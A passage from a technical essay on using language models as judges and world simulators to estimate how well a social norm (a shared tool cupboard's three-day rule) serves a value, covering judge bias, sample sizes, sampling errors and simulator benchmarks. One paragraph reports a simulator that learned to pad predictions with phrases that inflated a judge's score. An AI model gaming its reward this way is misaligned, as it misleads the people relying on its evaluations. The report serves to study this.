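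Either way, the numbers may be rough. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which language models struggled with numerical evaluation and with long, detailed contexts, and replaces the single judge with a series of smaller steps. For the cupboard, the judge could list who needed a tool and who got one, and the program could calculate the score from that list.

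Swapping the order of the two situations is a check that takes little enough compute to run on a sample of transitions. If the change from situation A to situation B scores 0.4, the change from B to A should score −0.4. If it scores −0.2 instead, the judge is probably adding about 0.1 to whichever situation comes second. Taking half the difference between the two scores, $(0.4 - (-0.2))/2 = 0.3$, removes a constant bias of this kind but requires a second call to the judge.

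An error of 0.1 is large here, because scores that cancel along a ten-step path can average at most 0.1. A judge with this bias would give the highest alignment degree that a perfect norm could earn to a street where nothing changes. The bias drops out of the relative alignment if it is the same in both worlds, but a researcher also has to check that it is.

Language models have biases of this kind when they choose between options. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six recent models play a game in which one player wins by matching the other. In the version where neither option was better, Gemma 4 31B, playing the matching side, picked the first option listed in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so nearly every time. A judge comparing two almost equal situations faces a similar choice, although Foster did not test judges.

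The other check is whether the scores for individual steps add up to the score for the whole path. Suppose Omar takes the drill home (0.1), still has it on Friday when Lena comes to ask (−0.3), and brings it back that evening (0.4). These scores sum to 0.2, so the judge should also give about 0.2 when it compares the first and last situations directly. If it gives 0.5, the alignment degree depends on how many steps the simulator used to describe the same events.

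A judge can pass one check and fail the other. The relative-gain scores from the prisoner's dilemma change sign when the states swap places, but they don't add up along a path. Sierra and colleagues' second reading of equality, which favours equality only if the player's own gain is not lower, fails even the swap check. Moving from totals of (6, 6) to (15, 6) scores 0.24, and moving back scores −0.6. Their definition allows this, and someone might feel a loss more than an equal gain. So a failed check shows a faulty judge only if the value is supposed to depend on the states alone.

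### How many paths

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of paths that is enough whatever the scores look like. If $x$ independent path averages all lie between $a$ and $b$, the chance that their mean $\bar{X}$ is off from the true average $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$P(|\bar{X}-\mu| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{2x\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

Path averages lie between −1 and 1, so $b-a=2$. Setting the right-hand side and $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 gives $x = 2\ln(40)/0.05^2$, or about 2,951 paths. With ten steps per path and three calls per step (agent, simulator and judge), this is 88,530 calls per norm. Adding a separate referee for step 3, or a swapped comparison at every step, would raise the total to 118,040.

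This is still not enough to assess the announced rule. In the earlier example, the rule raised the alignment degree from 0.1 to 0.2. If each estimate can be off by 0.05, their difference can be off by 0.1, which is as large as the effect. The paired difference between two paths can range from −2 to 2, so estimating the difference to within 0.05 takes four times as many pairs in the worst case.

| Goal | Paths | Calls |
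|---|---|---|
| One norm, within 0.05, any scores | 2,951 | 88,530 |
| Rule minus no rule, within 0.05, any scores | 11,805 pairs | 708,300 |
| One norm, within 0.05, if path averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 | 62 | 1,860 |
| 95% chance of seeing a harm that strikes one path in 1,000 | 2,995 | 89,850 |

The third row uses the ordinary normal approximation, $(1.96 \times 0.2 / 0.05)^2$, and is closer to what most researchers would need. They can estimate the standard deviation from a pilot run of about a hundred paths. If the scores cancel along each path, the averages lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and Hoeffding's inequality requires only 30 paths to get within 0.05. But an error of 0.05 is half the largest possible average, and getting within 0.005 again takes 2,951 paths.

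These numbers are practical for comparing a few rules, but not for searching through many. Montes and Sierra's search on their tax society allowed up to 250 million transitions, which would take 750 million calls here.

All these figures assume that each path starts from a newly drawn situation. If a researcher writes twenty starting situations and runs 150 paths from each, the interval computed from the 3,000 paths leaves out the uncertainty about situations that aren't among the twenty.

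To catch rare harms, the researcher also has to look at the worst paths directly. If a borrowed saw injures someone on one path in 1,000, the chance that 300 paths contain no injury is $0.999^{300}$, or about 0.74. Even when the injury does appear, it barely affects the average. A score of −1 on one of ten transitions, on one path in 1,000, lowers the alignment degree by 0.0001.

Researchers can find such harms with fewer simulated paths by starting from the dangerous situations. Suppose one loan in 100 involves a saw with a loose guard, and one in ten of those loans ends in an injury. Three hundred paths that all start with the loose guard will almost certainly include injuries, and the researcher can multiply their injury rate by 0.01 to estimate how often loans in general lead to an injury from a loose guard. The 0.01 has to come from a log or a stated assumption, because these paths can't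 be used to estimate it.

### Whether the samples come out at the right rates

The calculation above deals with the error from drawing too few paths. It assumes that the model draws outcomes at the right rates, which recent experiments give good reason to doubt.

Foster told the same six models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, testing nine values from 1% to 99%. When the models reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, they almost always picked the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never picked the less likely one. On average, the models' frequencies were off by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points.

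Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same thing mainly in GPT-4o, an older model. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is, can't fix this, because on some targets the model favoured one answer so strongly that a 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17, but the maximum is 2.

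Always choosing the likeliest action would distort the cupboard estimate badly. Suppose an agent model correctly assigns a 60% chance to a neighbour returning a tool on time without the rule and a 70% chance with it. If it always writes the likeliest action, every tool is returned in both worlds, and the estimated gain from the rule is 0 instead of 0.1. If the true rates were 45% and 55%, no tools would be returned on time without the rule and all of them would be with it, so the estimated gain would be 1 instead of 0.1. A confidence interval would not reveal the error, because identical paths have no spread, and an interval calculated from their spread has zero width around the wrong number.

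The models can state the probabilities much more accurately than they can sample from them. When Jang and colleagues asked for the probabilities in a single call instead of one sample at a time, the average *total variation distance* from the target on five tasks fell from 0.52 to 0.03. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, and it runs from 0 to 1.

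Much of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers publish every stage, Jang and colleagues found that the distance rose from 0.24 in the raw model to 0.44 after the last stage. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, also found that raw models pick digits from 0 to 9 much more uniformly than assistants do. A raw model might therefore be a better source of random outcomes, but it isn't a reliable one, since every raw model that Jang and colleagues tested failed on both targets that gave five options unequal probabilities.

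Gu and colleagues also tested a task close to norm enforcement, in which Gemini models acted as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability. An attacker facing a random patrol succeeds 75% of the time. The models inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who had learned the pattern would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time. If a simulated neighbour is supposed to check one tool in four at random, the same bias would leave some tools unchecked for the whole run, and their borrowers would have almost no chance of being caught.

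A model can also give rare events too much probability. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Training it on sampling tasks reduced this to 0.041, still about eight times the correct value. A rare injury could therefore be missing from the paths or appear in most of them, and drawing more paths would not correct either error.

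Step 4 keeps the history in the prompt, which adds another distortion. Foster showed models their previous choices and asked for ten decisions in a row. With a stated probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would give exactly three in about 12 of the 48. A simulated Omar who has returned the drill on time twice may be late the third time because the model is balancing out his earlier returns.

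The best-supported remedy is to draw the random numbers outside the model. The agent model lists Omar's possible actions with a probability for each, and an ordinary program picks one. The same works for the simulator in step 4. When Foster supplied random numbers in the letter task, all six models used them and the error fell to between 0.9 and 3 points, about what perfect sampling would give with that many draws.

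The program should make the draw itself, because models don't always use the random-number tool. In the matching game, Gemma 4 requested random numbers in only 7% of decisions once the prizes became unequal. The list of actions also needs an entry for "something else", which the model fills in if the draw lands on it, so that paths aren't limited to the actions already listed.

The probabilities a model writes down may be wrong. The small model Arabi and colleagues tested listed probabilities that were as far off as its samples. Even a better model may know a distribution given in the prompt but not how people on the street behave. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with real answers to 100 survey questions. Its distance from the real answers was 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people and 0.22 when it gave the distribution directly. A distance of 0.22 is still large next to the effect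 of a notice on a cupboard door.

### Too little variety

Simulated people also tend to resemble one another too much. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large earlier study in which simulated answers varied less than human answers for 154 of 164 outcomes.

A separate comparison, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), covers 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. All six models tested substantially understate the spread of life satisfaction, although they reproduce much of the pattern of who is better and worse off.

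For the cupboard, the missing variety matters most at the extremes. The three-day rule exists because a few borrowers keep tools for weeks, and a simulated street of moderately forgetful people has no such borrowers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) finds that most of the models it tests reproduce many of the effects found in experiments on business decisions, even though their answers vary less than human answers do. A simulation may therefore still show the difference between two norms when its distribution of behavior is wrong, but not if the norm mainly affects unusual people.

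### Running the paths in a program

A language model can write the world once, as a program, instead of writing each situation as it goes. For the cupboard, the program would track who has each tool, how long it has been out and who is waiting for it, with a probability that each borrower forgets. Each transition then takes almost no compute, and a random number generator draws outcomes with exactly the stated probabilities.

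The program has to include chance. *One Life to Learn* (2025) infers such programs for worlds with random events, and notes that the earlier system WorldCoder assumes a deterministic environment. With a deterministic cupboard program, Omar would forget the drill on every path or on none.

Researchers can also inspect a program far more thoroughly than a text simulator. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compares programs with the true environment in a puzzle that has 105,840 reachable states and four actions, giving 423,360 state-action pairs to check. In another of its environments, the true version lets the agent walk into lava, which ends the episode, while the program doesn't let the agent enter the lava. An agent looking for the best route behaves the same in both, since lava earns no reward. Someone measuring safety would get different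 answers, because the program blocks the harmful action instead of simulating it.

A program has a fixed list of variables, so this variant makes the open-ended environment closed again. Omar's cousin can borrow the drill only if the program has a variable for him. As a compromise, the simulator can keep writing text while a model converts each situation into a fixed list of features, which a formula then scores. The story stays open-ended, and only the scoring ignores what isn't on the list.

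### Correcting rollouts with real loans

A second variant keeps the simulator and measures its error on a small number of real cases. The statistical method is *prediction-powered inference*, which *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies to simulated surveys:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f(X_i)\right)$$

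The first term is the average of many simulated results. The second is the average gap between real outcomes $Y_i$ and simulated outcomes $f(X_i)$ for the same cases.

Suppose 3,000 simulated loans average 0.40. The neighbours record 50 real loans, which average 0.18, while simulated loans from the same 50 starting situations average 0.38. The simulator overestimates these cases by 0.20 on average, so the corrected estimate is $0.40 - 0.20 = 0.20$.

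According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the interval stays valid however poor the predictions are, and good predictions make it narrower. If the gaps between real and simulated loans have a standard deviation of 0.3, the corrected estimate is accurate to about ±0.08. The 50 real loans alone, with a standard deviation of 0.4, would give ±0.11. Running 30,000 rollouts instead of 3,000 would leave the margin at about ±0.08, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 loans. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) makes the same point about simulated experiments, where easily generated samples would otherwise shrink the interval to almost nothing.

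The real loans must be new to the simulator. If the researcher used them to tune its prompt, the gaps will look too small and the interval will be too narrow. The loans must also come from the world being simulated. Fifty loans from before the rule can correct the simulation without the rule, but the simulator might be wrong by a different amount once the notice goes up. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) avoids this problem by running each robot controller in a few real trials paired with simulated ones. The neighbours could do the same by trying the rule for a month.

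### Taking the paths from logs

If a platform has recorded many real interactions, the paths can come from its logs, and only the judge needs to be a language model. But the logs record how people behaved under the old rules. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that averaging records of one agent gives a severely biased estimate for a different agent, and the same problem arises when a new rule changes how neighbours behave.

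One correction weights each logged action by how much more or less likely it is under the new rule. If on-time returns go from 60% to 70%, each logged on-time return counts $0.7/0.6$ times and each late tool counts $0.3/0.4$ times. The weighted average is $0.35 - 0.15 = 0.2$, which matches the earlier figure for the announced rule. But the researcher must already know the 70% to compute these weights.

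The weights multiply over a path, so a few paths dominate the average. Suppose each path contains ten loans and the rule raises on-time returns from 60% to 90%. Each on-time return then has a weight of 1.5, and each other loan has a weight of 0.25. As a result, 1,000 logged paths carry about as much information as 41 paths recorded under the rule, according to a standard estimate of the effective sample size. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), which uses logs to compare settings for a health-coaching chatbot, evaluates one turn at a time and explicitly doesn't claim an unbiased value for long conversations.

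A similar problem arises when testing language models. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a model's risk measured on a fixed set of responses can differ from its risk in use, where the model writes its own responses.

Weighting the recorded paths can't make up for actions that are missing from the log. If the street has never had fines, no recorded path shows Omar paying one or refusing to. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models* handles new behaviour by training a simulator on the logs and generating new paths from it, so the estimate again depends on how well the simulator predicts the next state.

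## How accurately language models predict the next state

Suppose the simulator writes that Omar brought the drill back on Wednesday evening in the rain, and on the real street he brought it back on a dry Wednesday evening. The prediction is wrong about the weather and right about everything that matters for fair access. Whether it counts as accurate depends on what the researcher checks:

- *One-step accuracy* is the share of transitions a simulator predicts correctly when it has the real history and the real action in front of it.
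- *Rollout consistency* is how well a whole path holds up against the real world when the simulator runs on its own output.
- *Value-relevant accuracy* is how closely the simulated states match the real ones on the facts that determine the preference score, such as who needed a tool and who got one.

To estimate the alignment degree, the simulator must be accurate about value-relevant facts along whole rollouts. Let $\phi(s)$ be the facts in state $s$ that the judge uses. The expected score of the $d$-th transition depends only on how often each pair $(\phi(s_{d-1}), \phi(s_d))$ occurs at that step. If the intermediate terms cancel when the scores are summed along the path, the simulator only has to produce $\phi(s_l)$, the relevant facts in the last state, at the right frequencies.

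Errors about the weather then do no harm, but a simulator must still track some facts outside $\phi$. If it loses track of the fact that Omar has lent the drill to his cousin, a one-step check of the relevant facts finds no error on a day when nobody else needs the drill. The error shows only when Lena asks for the drill and the simulator gives it to her, even though it isn't in the house.

### From text games to trained simulators

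Li and colleagues point out that most tests before 2025 looked at single steps in a few environments. In the best-known test, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), Wang, Todd and colleagues tried to replace the program behind a text game with GPT-4. They took 31 small games, each based on an idea from science or everyday life, and recorded 76,369 transitions. A state was a structured list of objects and their properties, such as a sink that is off and a cup that is empty. GPT-4 received the true current state and an action, usually with the rules of the game, and wrote the next state. They scored it on 2,954 of the transitions.

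When something in the game changed, GPT-4 predicted the whole next state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. It was correct up to 77.1% of the time on the direct effects of an action, such as the tap being on after someone turns it, but at most 49.7% of the time on changes that the environment makes by itself, such as water filling the cup. Its mistakes clustered on properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge to predict, such as temperature.

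Four of the researchers tried the task on five games that GPT-4 had found hard, and averaged 80% accuracy, compared with GPT-4's 49%. They had picked the transitions so that GPT-4 would get about half of them right. The comparison therefore shows that the task is easy for people, but it is weak evidence of how large the gap is in general.

Language models' weakness at predicting changes that nobody directly causes matters for the cupboard, because the three-day rule is about time passing while a drill sits in someone's hall. Omar causes a change when he takes the drill, but nobody causes the third evening to arrive or Lena's job to come closer.

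*RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on the same games, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. The model's overall accuracy was 63.24%, close to the 64.76% the paper reports for GPT-4, but there is a large difference that the overall figure does not show.

| | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
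| Small model after training | 83.66% | 33.80% | 63.24% |
| GPT-4 | 73.90% | 51.60% | 64.76% |

GPT-4's 51.60% is below the 59.9% above because it comes from a version of the task in which the model writes only the differences between the two states. The three columns imply that nothing changes in about 59% of the test transitions. A program that always answered "nothing happens" would therefore score about 59% overall, a few points below both models. It would also give every norm an alignment degree of 0, since a step without change has a preference score of 0. Accuracy on steps where something happens is therefore important when choosing a simulator for this purpose.

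Li and colleagues compared prompting with training across five environments. They gave seven commercial models three worked examples each and trained a 7-billion-parameter open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recorded runs. A prediction counted only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task had succeeded.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
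| ALFWorld (household) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (laboratory) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (shopping site) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Trained models predicted the next state more accurately than prompted ones in every case, and a small trained model beat much larger prompted ones. In ALFWorld, agents also succeeded about as often in the trained simulators as in the real environment, even in room layouts and room types the simulators had not seen in training, so the simulators had not just memorized rooms.

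But the training took 40,000 recorded runs in each of the first three environments, 70,000 in the shop, and 160,000 recorded calls for the software tools. Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 runs in the first three environments, but was still rising at 160,000 calls for the software tools. A street with a tool cupboard has perhaps a few hundred recorded loans, so a researcher there would have to prompt a general model and accept accuracy closer to that in the middle column. The prompted models in that column date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

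### Why exact matching fails for free text

Some of the low scores in that table come from the scoring method. GPT-5 predicted 13% of SciWorld's responses exactly with no examples and 49% with three. The examples can teach a model some of the laboratory's rules, but they can also teach it how the program words its replies, and exact-match scoring doesn't distinguish between the two.

Counting shared words is no better. If the true next state is "Omar returned the drill", the false prediction "Omar never returned the drill" shares four words with it and gets a word-level F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.89. The true prediction "The drill is back in the cupboard" gets only 0.36.

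Exact matching is also misleading when outcomes vary by chance. Suppose 60% of borrowers return a tool on time. A perfect simulator would write a return 60% of the time and would agree with what a particular borrower did in $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of cases. A simulator that always writes a return would agree in 60% of cases. Exact matching therefore rewards the second simulator, even though it would ruin the estimate by having every tool returned on time. Foster and others found the same habit of always picking the most likely outcome when they asked models to sample.

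One remedy is to train and score simulators on the meaning of their predictions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) shows a trained simulator that describes the next state in its own words and leaves out details such as item numbers. When the next state is a customer's reply, the simulator's reasoning covers a range of possible replies, but its output is one likely reply. The rollout therefore includes only that reply unless a program samples from the range.

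Another way to measure accuracy is to have a judge compare the prediction with the real response. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,170 predictions this way. They ran five AI agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks, covering tool calls, web search, command lines, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. At selected steps, a simulator received the real history and the agent's action and predicted the environment's response. A judge model, GPT-5.2, then compared the prediction with the real response and scored it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

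The judge sorts the content into three kinds and marks each by a different standard. Results that follow from the history, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly. Details that were already in the environment, such as an installed software version, only have to be plausible. Timestamps and similar details only need the right format and a value in a sensible range.

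Zuo and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because it was best at telling real responses from simulated ones in a blind test. Two other judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the same predictions different absolute scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

The marks, averaged and rescaled to run up to 100, were modest.

| Simulator | Web search | Software engineering | All seven domains |
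|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 37.82 | 68.49 | 58.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.26 | 66.29 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.30 | 64.55 | 57.80 |
| Same Qwen model before simulator training | 30.81 | 64.44 | 54.74 |

The score of 58.71 is an average over five qualities, not the percentage of predictions that were right. Format was one of the two strongest qualities for every judge, and factuality was the weakest. Format doesn't matter when judging whether access is fair, so the average probably overstates how well these simulators would work for estimating whether a norm serves that value. The Qwen model leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point, and Zuo and colleagues had trained it with rewards based on the same five qualities.

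Every simulator scored lowest on web search, which resembles the street more than a command line does. Search results depend on facts outside the conversation that no rule generates. Accepting any plausible detail works for a version number in a software log, but it is also risky on a street. If any plausible reaction from Omar is accepted, every step can pass even though far more tools are returned on the simulated street than on the real one.

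During training, the simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised the judge's marks without making the predictions better. Zuo and colleagues reduced this by basing a tenth of the reward on a program's checks and requiring exact matches where possible. A simulator of the street could likewise inflate the preference score by ending each day with "and everyone was happy with the arrangement". A judge that scores only a list of who needed a tool and who got one is harder to influence this way.

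### Running on its own output

Wang and colleagues warned that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy per step would get a ten-step path right less than 1% of the time, since $0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$. This is the chance of getting every step right, which estimating the alignment degree does not require.

*CTE-Bench* (2026) tested how well language models predict the responses of software that keeps track of its own state, over 40 consecutive calls, with each prediction added to the history for the next. In the median scenario, the first wrong response came at the second or third call. At most 9.8% of scenarios were still entirely correct after ten calls, which corresponds to about 79% accuracy per call. The best model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, predicted all 40 responses correctly in 1.2% of scenarios, and no other model did so in any scenario.

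Later responses were still often right. DeepSeek's call-by-call score fell from 66.9% over the first ten calls to 53.6% over calls 21 to 40. After its first mistake, a path is partly wrong, but the errors may or may not affect the facts the judge uses.

Li and colleagues measured consistency with a replay ratio, which is the success rate of simulated actions when replayed in the real environment, divided by the agent's ordinary success rate there. Averaged over seven agents, their trained Qwen simulator scored 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. The WebShop score was lower mainly because search results there vary widely and the simulator had to invent them. This is why starting from real results helped the GPT-4o agent so much. In a simulation of the street, a researcher could likewise insert the real calendar of who needs what.

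A simulator's accuracy also depends on what it reads at each step. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) compares a simulator that reads its whole past output with one that reads only a compact written summary of the current state. When the simulator reads its whole past output, every earlier mistake stays in the input and can cause more errors. With the summary, accuracy on individual facts fell more slowly as the rollouts got longer. *PatchWorld* (2026) reports that small errors in wording can also compound in simulators written as programs, unless the program keeps correcting a stored picture of the world. For the cupboard, this is a reason to pass along a running list of the facts instead of the simulator's earlier prose.

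### A ranking that came out backwards

A high consistency ratio can hide a serious error. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues report these success rates for two agents, using the trained Qwen simulator:

| Agent | In SciWorld itself | In the simulator | Simulator actions replayed in SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.0% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 50.0% | 36.6% |

Claude is far ahead of GPT-4-turbo in the real program but slightly behind it in the simulator. In the simulator column, the simulator also determines whether a task has succeeded. The replays suggest that it recorded some of Claude's runs as failures when they would have worked, and some of GPT-4-turbo's as successes when they would have failed.

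The consistency ratio doesn't reflect this. It looks good, at 0.88 for Claude and 0.99 for GPT-4-turbo, because it compares the replays with reality and never uses the simulator's own result. The simulator column is more relevant here, because an alignment degree is calculated from the simulated states without replay, and a norm can't be replayed on a street in any case.

With 200 test games, a gap of 4 points is within sampling error, so the two agents may perform equally well in the simulator, but sampling error does not explain the disappearance of a 29-point lead. Across all seven agents, the simulator reversed the order of 5 of the 21 pairs. A second simulator, built from Llama3.1-8B, kept Claude ahead by 58.5% to 52.3% and reversed only one pair. The two simulators' one-step accuracies in SciWorld were 98.60% and 98.64%, too close to predict which would rank the agents better.

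One likely reason is that the event that settles the result is harder to predict than an ordinary step. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measured this in the same laboratory program. A simulator that kept training alongside the agent predicted 84% to 86% of responses exactly, and almost always predicted correctly whether the program would reject a command. It predicted only 73% to 75% of the steps that ended an episode. Average accuracy over all steps mostly reflects the ordinary ones, because each episode has many of them and only one ending. The return of a borrowed drill is a similar event, since the drill stays where it is on most days of a path.

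Simulators can still help agents make decisions. In WebShop, Li and colleagues had agents check a purchase in the simulator before paying. All seven agents did better, and GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks. Zuo and colleagues trained search agents in fictional worlds invented by their simulator, and these agents did better on real searches than agents trained with a live search engine. But a fictional world can teach an agent to search without matching any real frequencies. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats prediction accuracy and usefulness for decisions as separate properties, and notes that a model can fit the average next observation and still rank the available actions incorrectly. An estimate of alignment must rank the norms correctly and, if the number itself will be reported, get the frequencies right as well.

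### How far errors can move the average

To calculate how much a given one-step error could change the alignment degree, suppose that after any history and action, the simulator's distribution over next states is within total variation distance $e$ of the real one. Suppose also that the neighbours choose their actions in the same way in the simulation and in the real environment.

We can then imagine drawing a real path and a simulated path together. As long as they have been identical so far, we can draw the next states so that they agree with probability at least $1-e$. After $d$ steps, the chance that the two paths have separated is therefore at most

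$$1-(1-e)^d \leq de$$

A score lies between −1 and 1, so once the paths have separated, the scores of a step can differ by at most 2. The expected score of step $d$ is then off by at most $2de$. Averaging over all the steps gives

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{d=1}^{l} 2de = e(l+1)$$

For $e = 0.05$ and $l = 10$ this is 0.55, so getting one step in twenty wrong could move the result by more than a quarter of the scale from −1 to 1. Using $1-(1-e)^d$ instead of its upper bound $de$ lowers the figure to about 0.48.

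If the scores cancel along the path, the average is $(u(s_l)-u(s_0))/l$. Only the last state can be wrong, and grades differ by at most 1, so the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{l}\cdot le = e$$

This looks much better, but the largest possible result is then $1/l$, or 0.1, so an error of up to 0.05 can be half the largest result. The bound is useful only when the one-step error $e$ is well below $1/l$, where $l$ is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the one-step error that a researcher can tolerate.

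In a deterministic environment, $e$ is one minus the one-step accuracy. The trained SciWorld simulator's 98.6% accuracy gives $e = 0.014$ and a bound of about 0.15 over ten steps for scores that don't cancel. The 79% accuracy for WebShop gives a bound above 2, which is uninformative.

The error in the simulated alignment degree can be as large as the sharper bound allows. In one example, a street improves every day, and a judge scores each day +1 for improvement and −1 for decline. In the simulation, a quarrel that never happens on the real street breaks out with a 5% chance each day, and the street declines from then on. The true alignment degree is 1, but the simulated one is about 0.52.

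Usually the errors do less damage, because their effect depends on their direction as well as their number. Suppose that 60% of the neighbours who need a tool on a given Monday really have one ten days later. Simulator A's only error is to record each day that 3% of those still waiting got their tool when they did not. Of the 40% who should still be waiting at the end, only $0.97^{10}$, or 74%, are, so the simulated share with a tool is 70%. Simulator B makes five times as many mistakes, but it wrongly records people losing tools as often as it wrongly records them getting tools, so its final share is the correct 60% despite its lower one-step accuracy.

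$e$ can be the average error over the states that the real path visits, so the simulator doesn't have to be right about situations that never come up. But those states depend on which agent is acting and under which norm. Li and colleagues trained their simulators only on runs by a GPT-4o agent. That agent's simulated success rate in SciWorld was within 3 points of its real one, but Claude's was 20 points too low in the same simulator.

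### When two norms share the same errors

Researchers mostly want to compare norms, and errors that affect both norms equally cancel. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the errors in the two estimates, the relative alignment is off by $b_1 - b_2$, so a simulator could be badly wrong about both worlds and still estimate the difference correctly.

In the earlier example, neighbours returned 60% of tools on time without the rule and 70% with the notice on the door. The alignment degree was the return rate minus 0.5, so the true gain from the notice is 0.1. The gain that a flawed simulator estimates depends on its flaw.

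| Flaw in the simulator | Without the rule | With the notice | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Adds 10 points to every return rate | 70% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Halves the share of late tools | 80% | 85% | 0.05 |
| Characters follow a time limit in both worlds | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Characters obey every notice they read | 60% | 95% | 0.35 |

Subtracting one world's result from the other's removes the first flaw. Halving the late tools keeps the two worlds in the same order but understates the gain. Subtraction can't remove the last two flaws because they concern the rule itself.

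Some evidence suggests that simulators have flaws of this kind. In *OccuBench* (2026), language models simulate the workplaces in which other AI agents carry out professional tasks. GPT-5.2, acting as the simulator, invented rooms in an emergency department and dropped a specialist from a staff list. Another failure is *rule invention*, in which the simulator enforces constraints that nobody specified. A simulator that invents rules is a poor choice for simulating the world without a norm, because it may enforce one anyway.

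Another simulator in *OccuBench*, Qwen 3.5 Plus, did not show these failures. With either Qwen or Gemini Flash as the simulator, 24 of 28 pairs of agents ranked in the same order, including those among the top three. This is encouraging for large differences between agents, but less so for small ones, since the other 4 pairs swapped places when only the simulator changed. Two simulators can also agree and both be wrong about the world.

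*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests how well language models forecast what comes next, infer hidden facts and predict the effect of an intervention in structured worlds with many agents, where a game engine supplies the true outcome. The paper describes current models as "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators", and lists poorly calibrated effects among their weaknesses. Adopting a norm is an intervention, so a model that extrapolates trends well may simulate a street convincingly without a rule but wrongly predict the effect of a notice announcing it.

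A norm can also make a simulator less accurate by changing what people do. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* includes a run in which the simulator stayed fixed while the agent kept learning. As the agent's behaviour changed, the share of responses the simulator predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%. A simulator tuned on loans from before the rule has the same problem once the rule works. The more a norm changes behaviour, the more the simulated street differs from the data the simulator was tuned on, and the less reason we have to expect $b_1$ and $b_2$ to be equal.

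If the scores cancel along the path and each norm's estimate can be off by $e$, the ranking of two norms is certain only when the true gap between them exceeds $2e$. When both paths start from the same state, the gap can't exceed $1/l$, where $l$ is the number of steps. With ten steps and $e = 0.05$, $1/l$ and $2e$ are both 0.1, so no gap is large enough to make the ranking certain. Any confidence in it then has to come from evidence that the two estimates share errors.

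### Testing a simulator on the facts that count

Public benchmarks help to rule out poor simulators, but a good score on them doesn't show that a model can simulate a street. Almost all of a street's rules are implicit. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which checks simulators against programs whose correct response a computer can look up, says that environments with implicit rules need separate validation.

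A researcher with a log can run that validation directly. They set aside, say, 100 recorded needs for a tool, leave them out when writing the prompt, and run a ten-day rollout from each. For each day, they compare the share of simulated neighbours who have got the tool they needed with the share on the real street. Individual stories and wording don't have to match.

With 100 real cases, the real share on day ten is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. If the judge's grade is that share, and the scores cancel, dividing by ten steps makes this uncertainty 0.01 on the scale of the alignment degree. The test can therefore detect a simulator error of 0.03 but not one of 0.005. It should also cover rare cases, such as the borrower who keeps a saw for a month, because an error there would barely change the daily share.

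The test has to check predictions of a norm's effect as well as predictions of the street's state. If the neighbours have changed their rules, for example by adding a sign-out sheet last spring, the researcher can simulate the weeks before and after the change and check whether the simulated gain matches the recorded one.

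## How accurately language models simulate people

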